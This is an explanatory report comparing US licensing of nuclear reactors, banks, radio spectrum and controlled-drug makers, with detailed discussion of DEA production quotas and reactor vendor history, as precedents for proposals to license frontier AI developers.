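# Licences that limit entry: nuclear power, banking, radio spectrum and controlled drugs as precedents for AI

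## Four licensing regimes and the ways a licence can limit entry

A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license drivers, doctors, pubs and power stations, mainly to keep unfit people out of work that can hurt others, and most licences go to anybody who qualifies. But some licensing regimes have also kept the number of producers small. Economists call a new producer's arrival in a market *entry*, and a producer that is already there an *incumbent*. In the United States, the licensing of nuclear reactors, banks, radio transmitters and drug factories has limited entry in different ways. Since 2023, people debating whether governments should license the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have cited these regimes as precedents.

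### What each licence permits

A company that wants to run a commercial nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to manufacture, possess, use, import or export a reactor without one. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the plants operating in 2020 were all licensed in two steps, with a construction permit and then an operating licence. Since 1989 applicants have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which covers the construction and operation of one particular plant, according to the NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors*. The licence is therefore tied to both the plant and its owner, and a utility that wants another plant must apply again. The reactor vendor, the company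 that designs and sells the nuclear part of the plant, can ask the NRC to certify a design before anyone has chosen a site for it. Utilities can then rely on that certificate in their own applications.

A bank's licence is called a charter, which Scott (2022), in *An Analysis of Bank Charters and Selected Policy Issues*, describes as effectively a business licence. A bank's founders can apply for one either to a state regulator or to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. The charter lets an institution take deposits from the public and lend them out. A payday lender, which has no charter, may make loans but cannot fund them with deposits. Unlike a reactor licence, a charter covers the institution as a whole, whatever buildings it occupies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at least five people must apply together for a national charter,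 and the OCC gives preliminary approval, usually with conditions, before final approval. The founders also need the consent of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors when a bank fails, because national banks must carry its deposit insurance. States generally require the same of the banks they charter.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts, phone calls and satellite signals. The governing section of the U.S. Code, *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), provides for the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof", and only for limited periods. U.S. Code provisions on broadcasting set the longest term at eight years, which the FCC may renew. The licence is issued to the user of a frequency, often for a stated area and with a limit on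 power. The federal government's own transmitters are excluded, because the U.S. Code's *Government owned stations* leaves their frequencies to the President. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, put the number of licences at more than three million in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), including those held by amateur operators, television stations and mobile phone companies.

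The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Department of Justice, regulates makers of controlled drugs. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts these drugs into five schedules. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and Schedule II holds drugs that doctors prescribe but users readily abuse, such as morphine, oxycodone and amphetamine. A manufacturer must register each site with the DEA every year, so the permission attaches to both the factory and the company that runs it. For each Schedule I or II drug, the DEA also sets an *aggregate production quota*, the most that all US manufacturers together may make in a year, and allots each registered manufacturer a share. The aim is to prevent *diversion*, the passage of a controlled drug from lawful to unlawful hands.

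### Four ways to keep numbers low

The bluntest way to limit entry is a *numerical limit*, a rule that sets, or tells an agency to set, how many producers there may be or how much they may make. In the drug regime, Congress told the agency to limit bulk manufacture to a number of establishments that can adequately supply the country. Once that number is reached, the agency refuses even an applicant with a faultless factory and ample money. The agency also has to know what the right number is.

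Under a *need test*, the applicant must show that the market needs another producer, but the rule sets no number. Banking law retains a trace of this test. The factors that the FDIC must weigh before it insures a new bank include, according to Scott, the bank's capital, the character of its managers, its future earnings prospects and the "convenience and needs of the community" it would serve. An official can apply that last factor by considering whether the bank would serve local people well or whether the town needs another bank, and only the second reading makes it a need test. The earnings factor can also limit entry, because a new bank in a town with plenty of banks has poor prospects. The effect of these factors depends heavily on the officials who apply them. The phrase about convenience and needs was in the U.S. Code before Congress rewrote the section in 1989, yet the number of applicants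 has varied widely since. The OCC (2026) received fewer than four charter applications a year on average from 2011 through 2014, and 40 in the eighteen months to August 2026. The Comptroller blames the earlier shortage on regulators who signalled that new applicants were unwelcome. That is one administration's view of its predecessors, and low interest rates in the earlier period probably also discouraged founders by reducing the profits from lending.

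Reactor licensing uses an *entry standard*, a rule that admits everyone who meets stated conditions, however many there are. Congress directed the Commission to issue commercial licences "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants whose activities serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material they use, who are equipped to observe its safety standards and agree to do so, and who agree to provide technical information. That provision of the U.S. Code doesn't cap the number of licences, but the expense of meeting its conditions can keep the number low. NRC staff examine the site's earthquake risk and surrounding population, the plant's expected response to hypothetical accidents, its emergency plans, and the applicant's technical qualifications, and the owner must then build and run the plant as approved.

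The fourth device is an *exclusive right to a scarce input*. Two strong transmitters on the same frequency in the same town drown each other out, so a licence for one broadcaster can work only if the FCC refuses the frequency to the rest. Under the U.S. Code's *Licenses*, the FCC "shall grant to any applicant" a station licence if the public convenience, interest or necessity will be served. Anyone may found a broadcasting company, but it cannot broadcast without a frequency, so the number of broadcasters depends on how finely the government divides the spectrum and how much it keeps for itself. A newcomer may still enter by buying out a licence holder, if the FCC approves the transfer. A numerical limit on firms also allows entry by purchase, but the purchase adds no producer to the market in either case.

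These categories can be hard to tell apart, especially when a standard is open to everyone but only three firms can afford to meet it. For a customer looking for a supplier this year, this is no different from a numerical limit of three. But if a fourth company raises the money to meet the standard, the agency has to admit it, whereas under a numerical limit the agency would turn it away. If officials refuse to admit a company under an entry standard, it can go to court and argue that it met the conditions.

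Suppose, for example, that a market offers $12 billion of profit before entry costs, shared equally among the firms in it. If the technology costs each firm $2 billion, six firms can cover their costs. If a safety standard adds another $2 billion per firm, only three can. If demand then grows until the market offers $24 billion, six firms can meet the same standard and cover their costs, whereas a numerical limit of three would still admit only three. Real competitors would cut prices, so total profit would shrink as firms entered, which would lower these counts without changing the comparison. If the technology alone had cost $4 billion, the original $12 billion market would have supported only three firms even without a licence, and it would be a mistake to credit or blame the licensing regime for the small number.

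The case therefore belongs with the entry standards, with one reservation. A regulator who knew the industry's costs could set the standard so that only three firms could meet it, and raise it whenever costs fell, which would in effect be a numerical limit. Outsiders cannot know a regulator's intent, but they can ask whether each requirement reduces danger roughly in proportion to its cost, and whether incumbents must meet it too.

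### Firms, plants and output

A numerical limit may apply to firms, plants or total output, and a tight limit on one of these can leave the others unrestricted.

The NRC licenses each nuclear plant separately, and a single utility may own many. The DEA's production quota limits total output, which could come from two manufacturers or from twenty. Bank charters are issued to firms, so the number of charters reveals little about how business is divided among them. Scott's figures for September 2021 show 4,914 insured banks and savings institutions, of which 1,019, or 21 percent, had national charters and held about 65 percent of the assets. The FDIC (2026) counted 4,238 insured institutions in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 700 fewer than in September 2021. Scott attributes the long decline to closures and consolidation. A merger reduces the number of firms but does not necessarily reduce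 the number of branches or loans.

Which of the three to limit depends on where the danger lies. If every reactor carries its own chance of an accident, putting ten under one owner does not reduce the number that could fail, although an experienced owner may run each of them better. With drugs, the worry is partly about quantity, since making fewer pills leaves fewer that could be diverted to illegal use. A cap on the number of manufacturers would do little about that if each could expand at will. A limit on firms makes most sense where the regulator would struggle to monitor many separate organisations. Limits on output also affect entry, because when the total is fixed, a newcomer's share has to come out of somebody else's, which gives every incumbent a reason to object.

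### Who gains from a limit

*Rent*, in economics, is profit above the normal level that a producer earns because something keeps others out. The invented market above shows that having few firms does not necessarily create rent. With a numerical limit of three and no costly standard, each firm takes in $4 billion, spends $2 billion to enter, and keeps $2 billion as rent. With the costly standard, each of the three firms also takes in $4 billion but spends all of it to enter, leaving no rent. The customer has three suppliers in both cases. But firms that entered before the standard existed, and that the regulator exempts from it, keep as rent what the standard would have cost them, which is one reason an incumbent may welcome a strict rule for newcomers. Where the limit comes from an exclusive right, the rent goes to whoever first receives the right, unless the government charges for it. An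 auction can move much of the rent to the Treasury.

On the public-interest account, governments limit entry to prevent harm that the market would not prevent by itself. Neighbours of a reactor have no say in how carefully its owner runs it, and depositors cannot inspect a bank's loans. Wheeler's Brookings article gives the old example of a 1552 statute in which the English Parliament required licences for alehouses to curb "abuses and disorders". Limiting the number of producers, rather than only setting standards, needs a further argument, for instance that inspectors can watch only a few producers closely or that competition would tempt producers to cut corners.

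The economist George Stigler gave a private-interest account of regulation in 1971, arguing that industries as a rule obtain regulation for their own benefit and that any industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. A few firms each gain a great deal from a barrier to entry and will pay lobbyists to get it, while the millions of customers who bear the cost each lose too little to organise. Would-be entrants lose most, but they may not yet exist to oppose the barrier.

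*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, and it can happen even to an agency created with good intentions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) names the usual channels: concentrated industries lobby, hire former regulators and shape the wording of rules. Wheeler describes capture in broadcasting, where licences were supposed to bring competition and a diversity of voices as well as clear signals. In his account, the industry gradually weakened those obligations until the licences mainly protected the businesses that held them. He is only one former chairman and gives no measurements, but his account is more credible because it reflects badly on his own agency. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled airline routes between the states, is a popular but more ambiguous example. A column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture*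 (2026), points out that the board approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. A captured board would do that, but so would an honest one whose members believed that new competition would ruin the existing airlines and make flying worse.

The two accounts are hard to separate because the same rule often fits both. In the economist Bruce Yandle's standard illustration, from 1983, Baptists and bootleggers both favour a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because it brings them customers. Incumbents' support for a limit therefore does not prove that the limit was useless. Stronger evidence would be a limit that stays in place after the danger has gone, or one that exempts incumbents who pose the same danger as newcomers.

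People concerned with AI study these cases because many of them want, or fear, a similar licence for AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described how licences might cover computing clusters, training and deployment. The campaign group ControlAI would require a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the NRC as one of its models. These proposals are entry standards in form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds control of a scarce input, by suggesting that companies get the latest AI chips only if they take part. Wheeler and the essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective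 for addressing AI risks* are among the critics who reply that licensing would protect incumbents. An executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and in July it cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* both describe the result as licensing in practice, with no statute to set out who may enter and on what terms.

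## A limit written into law: makers of controlled drugs

Congress wrote down the terms of entry for makers of the most tightly controlled drugs. Section 823(a)(1) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code applies to bulk manufacturers, which make a drug's active ingredient rather than the finished tablets or vials. When one of them applies to make a Schedule I or II drug, the DEA weighs six factors to decide whether registering it would serve the public interest. Five resemble an entry standard and include the applicant's criminal record, past experience and safeguards against theft. The other is a numerical limit. Congress told the DEA to prevent diversion by restricting manufacture "to a number of establishments which can produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply" "under adequately competitive conditions".

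Congress set no number, and the two phrases can favour different ones. Suppose two factories could make all the morphine the country needs. Each additional site is another place from which morphine could be diverted, which is a reason to stop at two. But two sellers may find it easy to keep prices high, and if one factory burns down, the other may be unable to make up the shortfall. Those are reasons to license a third factory and perhaps a fourth. The number of licences therefore depends a good deal on what counts as adequate competition and who decides.

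### From a limit to a discretion

The DEA gave itself discretion over how many manufacturers to register through a regulation, 21 CFR 1301.33(b). The agency need not limit the number merely because fewer manufacturers could supply the country, so long as the larger number is consistent with effective controls against diversion. It may register a third morphine maker when two could meet demand, but the regulation doesn't oblige it to.

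In *Noramco v. DEA* (2004), an established maker of opiate ingredients asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to overturn a competitor's registration. The court refused, which left the DEA free to admit another firm to a market that existing firms could already supply.

The DEA used the same discretion to refuse Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts who wanted to grow cannabis for researchers. Since 1968, researchers had depended on a single grower, the University of Mississippi, which worked under a federal contract later administered by the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a government research institute. According to the DEA's *Lyle E. Craker; Denial of Application* (2009), Mississippi held about 1,055 kilograms of cannabis for NIDA in August 2005. DEA staff argued that this was plenty, that section 823(a) gave no basis for adding a producer,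 and that Massachusetts could bid for the contract when it next came up.

Mary Ellen Bittner, the administrative law judge who heard the case, recommended in 2007 that the DEA register Craker. Agency precedent supported two readings of the law. Under one, the DEA could disregard competition if the applicant had effective controls against diversion, while under the other it had to ask whether competition was adequate. Bittner found for Craker under both. She thought the risk of diversion was minimal. She also found that Mississippi's cannabis was generally good enough, but that NIDA had refused to supply some researchers who already had a DEA registration and the federal health department's approval.

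The head of the DEA rejected Bittner's recommendation in January 2009, partly on the ground that the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the main international drug treaty, ruled out the registration. A federal appeals court in Boston upheld the denial in 2013. Much of the disagreement was about what form competition had to take. Agency staff had in mind universities bidding every few years to be the sole grower, while Bittner had in mind several sources operating at once, so that a researcher turned away by one could try another. Bittner had the better argument about researchers' access. Bidding may hold down what the government pays, but it doesn't help a researcher whom NIDA has refused, because the next winner would also ship only to people NIDA approved.

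The DEA announced in 2016 that it would accept more growers, and in December 2020 it issued a rule to register them. Mississippi's 52-year monopoly on growing ended because officials reinterpreted section 823(a)(1), which Congress had not rewritten in the meantime. The new growers could not sell freely, because the government took a monopoly on wholesale. According to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the Justice Department had concluded in 2018 that the treaty obliged the agency to buy each registered grower's crop, set the price and resell it to eligible buyers, charging the grower a fee.

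The law limits the number of makers of controlled drugs but sets no figure, which in practice has given the DEA discretion over whom to admit. The DEA has used that discretion to let a competitor into the opiate business and to keep one out of the cannabis business, and the courts accepted both decisions.

### Three quotas

The DEA also limits output, through three kinds of quota that Wosińska and Graham (2026), in *Bound by Quota*, describe in detail.

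The top tier is the aggregate production quota, the national ceiling. The DEA expresses it as a weight of active ingredient, so a kilogram of oxycodone counts the same whether it ends up in weak tablets or strong ones. The agency estimates the country's medical, scientific and industrial needs, adds lawful exports and reserve stocks, publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final order. It relies heavily on past sales and on forecasts from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Intermediate chemicals have ceilings too. Hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, is made from a poppy extract called oripavine, so too small a quota for oripavine would limit hydromorphone production even if hydromorphone's own quota were large. According to the DEA, the system covered 57 substances in 1995 and covers 370 in 2026, though most of those in Schedule I have quotas of 30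 grams or less.

Each factory that makes an active ingredient receives a *manufacturing quota*, and these quotas cannot add up to more than the national ceiling. A manufacturer applies by 1 May for the following year's quota and reports its sales, stocks and production plans.

A company that turns the ingredient into finished medicine needs a *procurement quota*, which lets it buy a stated amount. The DEA, not Congress, created this quota, through regulation. Wosińska and Graham put the number of individual quota decisions at about 4,000 a year even before 2023, when the agency began splitting each factory's allowance into separate amounts for commercial production, product development, packaging and other uses.

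Suppose the DEA sets the national ceiling for a drug at 900 kilograms, and two incumbents, Alder and Birch, and a newcomer, Cedar, together ask for 1,200. The agency could cut every request by a quarter, or it could divide the 900 kilograms according to last year's sales.

| Company (invented) | Sold last year (kg) | Requested (kg) | Share if DEA cuts all requests equally (kg) | Share if DEA follows past sales (kg) |
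|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 500 | 600 | 450 | 600 |
| Birch | 250 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Cedar (newcomer) | 0 | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 750 | 1,200 | 900 | 900 |

The DEA does not apply either formula mechanically, but it does consider an applicant's historical market share, among other data. The more weight it gives that share, the worse Cedar does.

Suppose the agency cuts all requests equally, and a tablet maker has a procurement quota for 200 kilograms and a contract to buy them from Cedar. Cedar is allowed to make only 150. The tablet maker has permission to buy another 50, but can get them only from supplies that would otherwise go to Alder's and Birch's customers. A larger procurement quota would let it compete for more of the same 900 kilograms.

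Then Alder's factory breaks down in June, after making 225 of its 450 kilograms. Birch has idle equipment but no spare quota. According to Wosińska and Graham, the DEA has generally held that it cannot take unused quota from a company that has broken no rule, so it waits for the company to give the quota up. Alder has good reason not to, because next year's share depends partly on this year's record. The agency has already handed out all 900 kilograms, so it normally has to raise the national ceiling before giving Birch more, and that can take months. If nothing changes, the three companies finish the year having made 675 kilograms, leaving a quarter of the quota unused and patients short of the drug.

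### The quotas for 2026 and 2027

The DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) took effect on 5 January. The table converts some of the document's figures from grams to kilograms. "For sale" marks an ingredient that manufacturers will sell as it is rather than convert into another controlled drug.

| Drug | Main use | 2026 quota set in January (kg) | Did DEA raise it on 10 November? |
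|---|---|---|---|
| d-amphetamine (for sale) | Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 26,450 | Yes |
| d,l-amphetamine | ADHD | 24,234 | Yes |
| Methylphenidate (for sale) | ADHD | 58,283 | Yes |
| Hydromorphone | Severe pain | 1,949 | Yes |
| Oxycodone (for sale) | Pain | 50,238 | No |
| Hydrocodone (for sale) | Pain | 26,978 | No |
| Fentanyl | Anaesthesia and severe pain | 731 | No |
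| Marijuana | Research | 6,675 | No |

The heroin quota was 150 grams, and for every Schedule I or II substance that the order did not list, the quota was zero.

The agency received 5,044 comments on its proposal during a 15-day comment period, which it had shortened partly because of that autumn's government shutdown. Many came from patients who could not fill prescriptions. Palliative care groups and manufacturers objected to cutting the quotas for hydromorphone, morphine and fentanyl while the FDA listed their injectable forms as in shortage. The DEA replied that injectables use less than 5 percent of the relevant quotas, so a shortage of them does not usually call for higher quotas. It also said that its opioid quotas would meet all legitimate needs for 2026.

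Ten months later the DEA raised the hydromorphone quota anyway, along with those for methylphenidate and two forms of amphetamine. PolicyRisk's *DEA Proposes Changes to Drug Quota Applications* notes that the order, Federal Register document 2026-22842, took effect on the day it was published, 10 November. According to the DEA's list of notices, the agency acted under section 826(h), which covers drug shortages and let it move faster than it could with a proposal and a round of comments. But Wosińska and Graham say that a batch of active ingredient usually takes three to four months to produce, and further weeks or months to make into medicine. Hardly any drug that a factory started making because of the order could therefore reach a pharmacy before 2027.

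The DEA proposed its 2027 quotas on the same day and invited comments until 10 December, so none is final yet. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027 While Previewing Separate Marijuana Proposal* that the agency wants to dramatically raise the quotas for certain psychedelics.

### Opioid quotas that followed demand

The prescription opioid epidemic was the quota system's largest test. The Justice Department's inspector general, who audits the DEA, reported in 2019 that the agency raised the oxycodone quota by roughly 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, while opioid overdose deaths climbed. The DEA did not cut the quota substantially until 2017.

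The method of setting quotas largely explains this. If the DEA estimates need from past sales, then sales from clinics that hand out prescriptions for cash count as need, and the next quota allows for them and for further growth. A quota that rises with demand cannot restrain it, so the quotas probably did little to limit output in those years.

Congress tried to break the link in the SUPPORT Act of 2018. The DEA must now estimate how much of five opioids (fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and hydromorphone) is diverted or abused, and reduce their quotas accordingly. Its estimates draw on records of prescriptions that were paid for in cash, or that show signs of over-prescribing or of patients collecting prescriptions from several doctors. Commenters on the 2026 quotas objected that people also change doctors when one retires, and pay cash when they lose their insurance. The DEA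 answered that, in its experience, few legitimate prescriptions meet these criteria, but it gave no figure.

Cuts followed, and the oxycodone quota for 2026 is roughly a third of its level in the mid-2010s. It is doubtful that the cuts did much good. Wosińska and Graham credit the decline in pill abuse mainly to measures aimed at prescribing: state databases that let doctors see a patient's other prescriptions, federal prescribing guidelines, insurers' controls, and prosecutions of corrupt clinics. They favour loosening the quotas, so this conclusion suits them, but the timing supports it, since opioid prescribing had been falling for several years before the first large cut. Overdose deaths nevertheless kept rising for years, driven by fentanyl from clandestine laboratories, which the quotas do not cover.

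It is just as hard to establish how much harm the cuts did. Patients with chronic pain told the DEA that they went from pharmacy to pharmacy and that others had killed themselves. The agency pointed out that the FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone tablets. Commenters also attributed the difficulty to the limits that wholesalers have placed on each pharmacy's orders since the legal settlements over the epidemic. A pharmacy that orders more may lose its supplier. According to PolicyRisk, the DEA based its proposed cuts for 2026 on an average fall of 10.56 percent in medical use of the affected opioids between 2023 and 2024. Sales data alone cannot show why use fell. If doctors wanted to prescribe less, the quota was again following demand, this time downwards. If the fall came partly from patients who gave up looking, the agency was treating an earlier shortage as evidence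 of lower need.

### Stimulant shortages

The complaint about stimulants is the reverse, that the quota has been too tight, and it isn't new. In 2011 and 2012 many people with ADHD struggled to get medicines containing amphetamine, and the DEA eventually raised the quota under pressure from patients and legislators, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DEA had missed its own deadlines for answering quota applications in every year from 2001 through 2014. Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?* reports that some manufacturers blamed late decisions for causing or worsening shortages. The DEA denied responsibility, and the GAO could not confirm the link, partly because it doubted the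 reliability of the DEA's data.

The latest shortage began in 2022 with mixed amphetamine salts, best known as Adderall. Prescriptions had been growing steadily when an important factory had manufacturing problems. Doctors switched patients to methylphenidate and lisdexamfetamine, whose quotas were based on stable demand, and those drugs ran short too. In 2023 the DEA and the FDA answered critics in a joint letter, which said that manufacturers had used only about 70 percent of their amphetamine quota in 2022.

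That figure supports the DEA's case that the quota did not start the shortage, and Wosińska and Graham also name rising demand and the factory's troubles as the triggers. But the figure doesn't settle whether the quotas prolonged the shortage. In the invented market above, the three companies used 75 percent of the total, yet the quota still prevented Birch from replacing what Alder failed to make. Judging the real case would require knowing which companies had quota left in 2022 and which had idle equipment, information the DEA treats as confidential.

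There is some evidence that the ceilings move slowly. By Wosińska and Graham's count, the DEA issued 383 aggregate quotas from 2021 through 2025 and adjusted only 20 of them mid-year, and six of those adjustments were cuts. In October 2025, with the shortage in its third year, it raised the d-amphetamine quota from 21.2 million to 26.5 million grams. It still denied that medical demand exceeded the old ceiling and said companies needed the extra to develop new products, according to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time*. That explanation is harder to apply to November 2026, when the agency raised the same quota under a provision for shortages.

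Lisdexamfetamine is the case most relevant to entry. Its original brand, Vyvanse, lost its exclusive rights in August 2023, and several makers of generic copies sought procurement quota. When a popular drug of this kind loses protection, sales of the brand usually fall by 75 to 85 percent within six months, but sales of Vyvanse fell only modestly. Wosińska and Graham infer from this that the DEA must have given the quota to the brand's maker and not to the newcomers, though production trouble at the generic companies could also explain the sales figures. The rules on stock also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Since 2023 the DEA has expected most holders of procurement quota to keep no more than 35 percent of a year's shipments on hand, and it calculates the allowance from last year's shipments as well as this year's. A company that shipped nothing last year therefore starts with a small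 allowance just when it needs to build up supplies.

These companies already had the FDA's approval and the DEA's registration. The number of registered firms can therefore overstate how many are free to compete. FDA data list up to five makers of hydromorphone's active ingredient and eleven firms with authority to sell the medicine, but those counts don't show how the DEA divides a fixed total among them.

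Wosińska and Graham would keep aggregate quotas but include an emergency reserve in them, let companies carry unused quota into the next year, and abolish procurement quotas. In *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, a Brookings paper published in September 2026, Wosińska goes further and argues for moving the whole system from the DEA to the FDA. A health agency would probably give more weight to shortages than a police agency does. But it would still have to forecast demand, and it could repeat the mistake of the 2000s if it assumed that all sales reflected need.

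### The treaty behind the quotas

The United States has a treaty obligation to keep these controls. The Single Convention, which took effect for the United States in 1967, requires its members to license drug manufacturers, set quotas that keep production within lawful needs, and send an international board annual estimates of consumption and stocks. Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in large part to carry out these duties.

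Countries still have considerable discretion under the treaty. Canada and the United Kingdom are also parties to it, and Wosińska and Graham report that both countries put health authorities in charge of medical narcotics and rely mainly on supervising prescriptions and pharmacies, without tight national caps on production. So although the treaty can explain why the United States has quotas, it can't explain their form.

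American rules also limit entry from abroad. The DEA registers only factories on US territory, though foreigners may own them, and imports of Schedule II medicines are rare. Manufacturers must, however, import opium or poppy straw as raw material, because the country has no commercial opium harvest. Under a regulation dating from 1981, at least 80 percent of narcotic raw material must normally come from India and Turkey, and the rest from a short list of other countries. The rule was meant to support traditional suppliers that had cooperated in controlling diversion, and to discourage other countries from planting poppies for the American market. In effect, it limits the number of countries that can supply that market. This may well make the trade easier to police, but it also gives India and Turkey a protected share whatever their price, and leaves American drug makers exposed to a bad harvest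 in either country.

### Cannabis after rescheduling

The quotas in the Controlled Substances Act apply to drugs in Schedules I and II, so moving a drug to Schedule III would ordinarily free it from them. On 28 April 2026 the Justice Department moved FDA-approved medicines containing cannabis, and cannabis under a state medical licence, to Schedule III. All other cannabis stayed in Schedule I. But the rescheduled categories are still tied to the quota system. The bulk material for the approved medicines remains in Schedule I under the ordinary quotas, and the DEA requires state-licensed cannabis to meet the quota requirements of the Single Convention.

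The rule on who may enter has changed. A grower with a state medical licence can now apply for federal registration through an expedited process, and the DEA must grant it unless doing so would conflict with the public interest or the treaty. In judging the public interest, the agency applies the provisions for less dangerous drugs, which lack section 823(a)(1)'s instruction to limit the number of establishments. For these growers, an entry standard has replaced the numerical limit. Forty states have legalised medical cannabis, so the number of potential entrants is large. Researchers registered with the DEA may also buy from state licensees that hold a federal registration, which gives them the choice of suppliers that Craker's supporters hoped for.

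The government monopoly on wholesale trade that the treaty requires is mostly a formality. A registered grower names a nominal price, such as one dollar, and stores the crop where the DEA has access to it. The agency buys the crop at that price and sells it back for the same price plus an administrative fee. In May 2026, challengers asked the appeals court in Washington to review the rule, arguing among other things that it conflicts with the treaty.

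How much the newcomers may grow is still undecided. The marijuana quota of 6,675 kilograms dates from before the rule and would cover only a small part of what patients in forty states buy. *DEA Adjusts Cannabis-Related And Psychedelic Drug Production Quotas For 2026* (Angell, 2026) reports that a DEA notice published on 25 November proposed adjusting several cannabis-related quotas for 2026 and previewed separate limits for medical marijuana. If those limits are low, growers who registered easily will be in Cedar's position, asking for a share of a total that the incumbents could use up by themselves.

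## Entry barriers from cost: the exit of US reactor vendors

Congress told the DEA to limit the number of drug makers, but no US rule capped the number of reactor vendors. Each licence covered a plant and its owner, and by the end of 1988 the NRC had licensed 110 plants belonging to 64 utilities, according to GAO. The number of vendors still fell. *Does the U.S. Nuclear Industry Have a Future?* (Hibbs, 2017) counts about half a dozen in the two decades when American utilities built nearly all their plants, and only two, General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse, in 2017. If licensing reduced the number, it did so indirectly, by making plants so expensive that utilities stopped buying them.

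### Two licences for each plant

These plants went through two-step licensing under Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A utility could apply for a construction permit with only a preliminary design. It applied for an operating licence once it had settled the design in detail, typically about two years into construction. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power, handled licensing until 1975, when the NRC took over.

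This arrangement let a utility start building before it had finished designing, which saved time as long as the rules stayed the same. If they changed, a new requirement could apply to a plant that was already half built. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) gives several examples. After a federal court ruled in the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects, the AEC demanded new impact statements for every plant not yet operating. By October 1972 an estimated 48 plants had suffered construction delays. Also in 1971, a study of emergency core cooling, the back-up system that keeps the fuel from overheating if normal cooling fails, delayed five plants and led to changes costing about $4 million per reactor.

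The largest interruption followed the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, when part of a reactor's core melted. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months and began requiring approved evacuation plans before licensing a plant.

Delay is expensive even if nobody has to tear anything out. Suppose a utility has borrowed and spent $1 billion on a plant when a new rule requires $50 million of changes and a two-year wait. At 10 percent a year, interest on the $1 billion adds $210 million during the wait. The plant's *overnight cost*, which is what it would cost if it were built instantly and so accrued no interest, rises by only $50 million.

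Utilities also waited longer for construction permits, an average of 10.5 months for units with applications filed in 1966 and 37.7 months for those filed in 1970. Members of the public could contest an application at a hearing, and contested cases generally took longer. But Montgomery and Quirk found that the wait for uncontested applications also grew, from 8.7 months to 28.3, though there were only three of them in 1970. They blame the delays on overloaded AEC staff and changing rules as well as on opponents.

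Many states applied a need test by requiring a utility to obtain a certificate of convenience and necessity before it built a plant. One common ground for refusal was that forecast demand didn't justify another plant. According to the Energy Information Administration, refusals had forced utilities to cancel six reactors by the end of 1982. The need test was the closest American reactor regulation came to limiting numbers, and it limited the number of plants rather than the number of vendors.

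### Six vendors and a price war

In December 1963 GE agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity, with no subsidy. Coal plants then cost between $110 and $160 per kilowatt, and nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal. Under a fixed-price or "turnkey" contract, the vendor designed and built the whole plant, took it through licensing, handed it over ready to run, and paid for any increase in costs.

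Westinghouse had already sold two subsidised plants on such terms and now offered prices close to GE's. The two companies sold 13 reactors this way between December 1962 and the middle of 1966, when GE withdrew the offer. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that the two companies together lost roughly $1 billion on these plants, for which the utilities reported costs of $1.25 billion. Their plant-by-plant figures come from an AEC cost model with a poor record, and they call them educated guesses, but correspondence with executives of both companies suggested a similar total. GE may have expected later plants to be cheaper, or the vendors may have been willing to pay to demonstrate that large reactors worked. Utilities were persuaded, and in 1967 they ordered about 30 reactors, all but one at their own risk.

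Smaller makers, including General Atomic and Allis-Chalmers, also offered fixed prices near the Oyster Creek level. A company without GE's other businesses could hardly have absorbed losses like GE's, so the price war was a barrier to entry that no regulator had created. Large companies could still enter the market. Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, both established boiler makers, won orders for large reactors from 1966, while the two-step licence was fully in force.

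| Vendor | US orders | Last US order before 1990 | What became of its reactor business by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 6 fixed-price reactors, 1962–66; 40 reactors under construction or on order in 1981 | 1978 | Still a vendor |
| General Electric | 7 fixed-price reactors, 1963–66; 35 under construction or on order in 1981 | 1974 | Still a vendor |
| Combustion Engineering | Large reactors from 1966; 21 under construction or on order in 1981 | 1977 | The Swiss-Swedish group ABB bought the company around 1990 |
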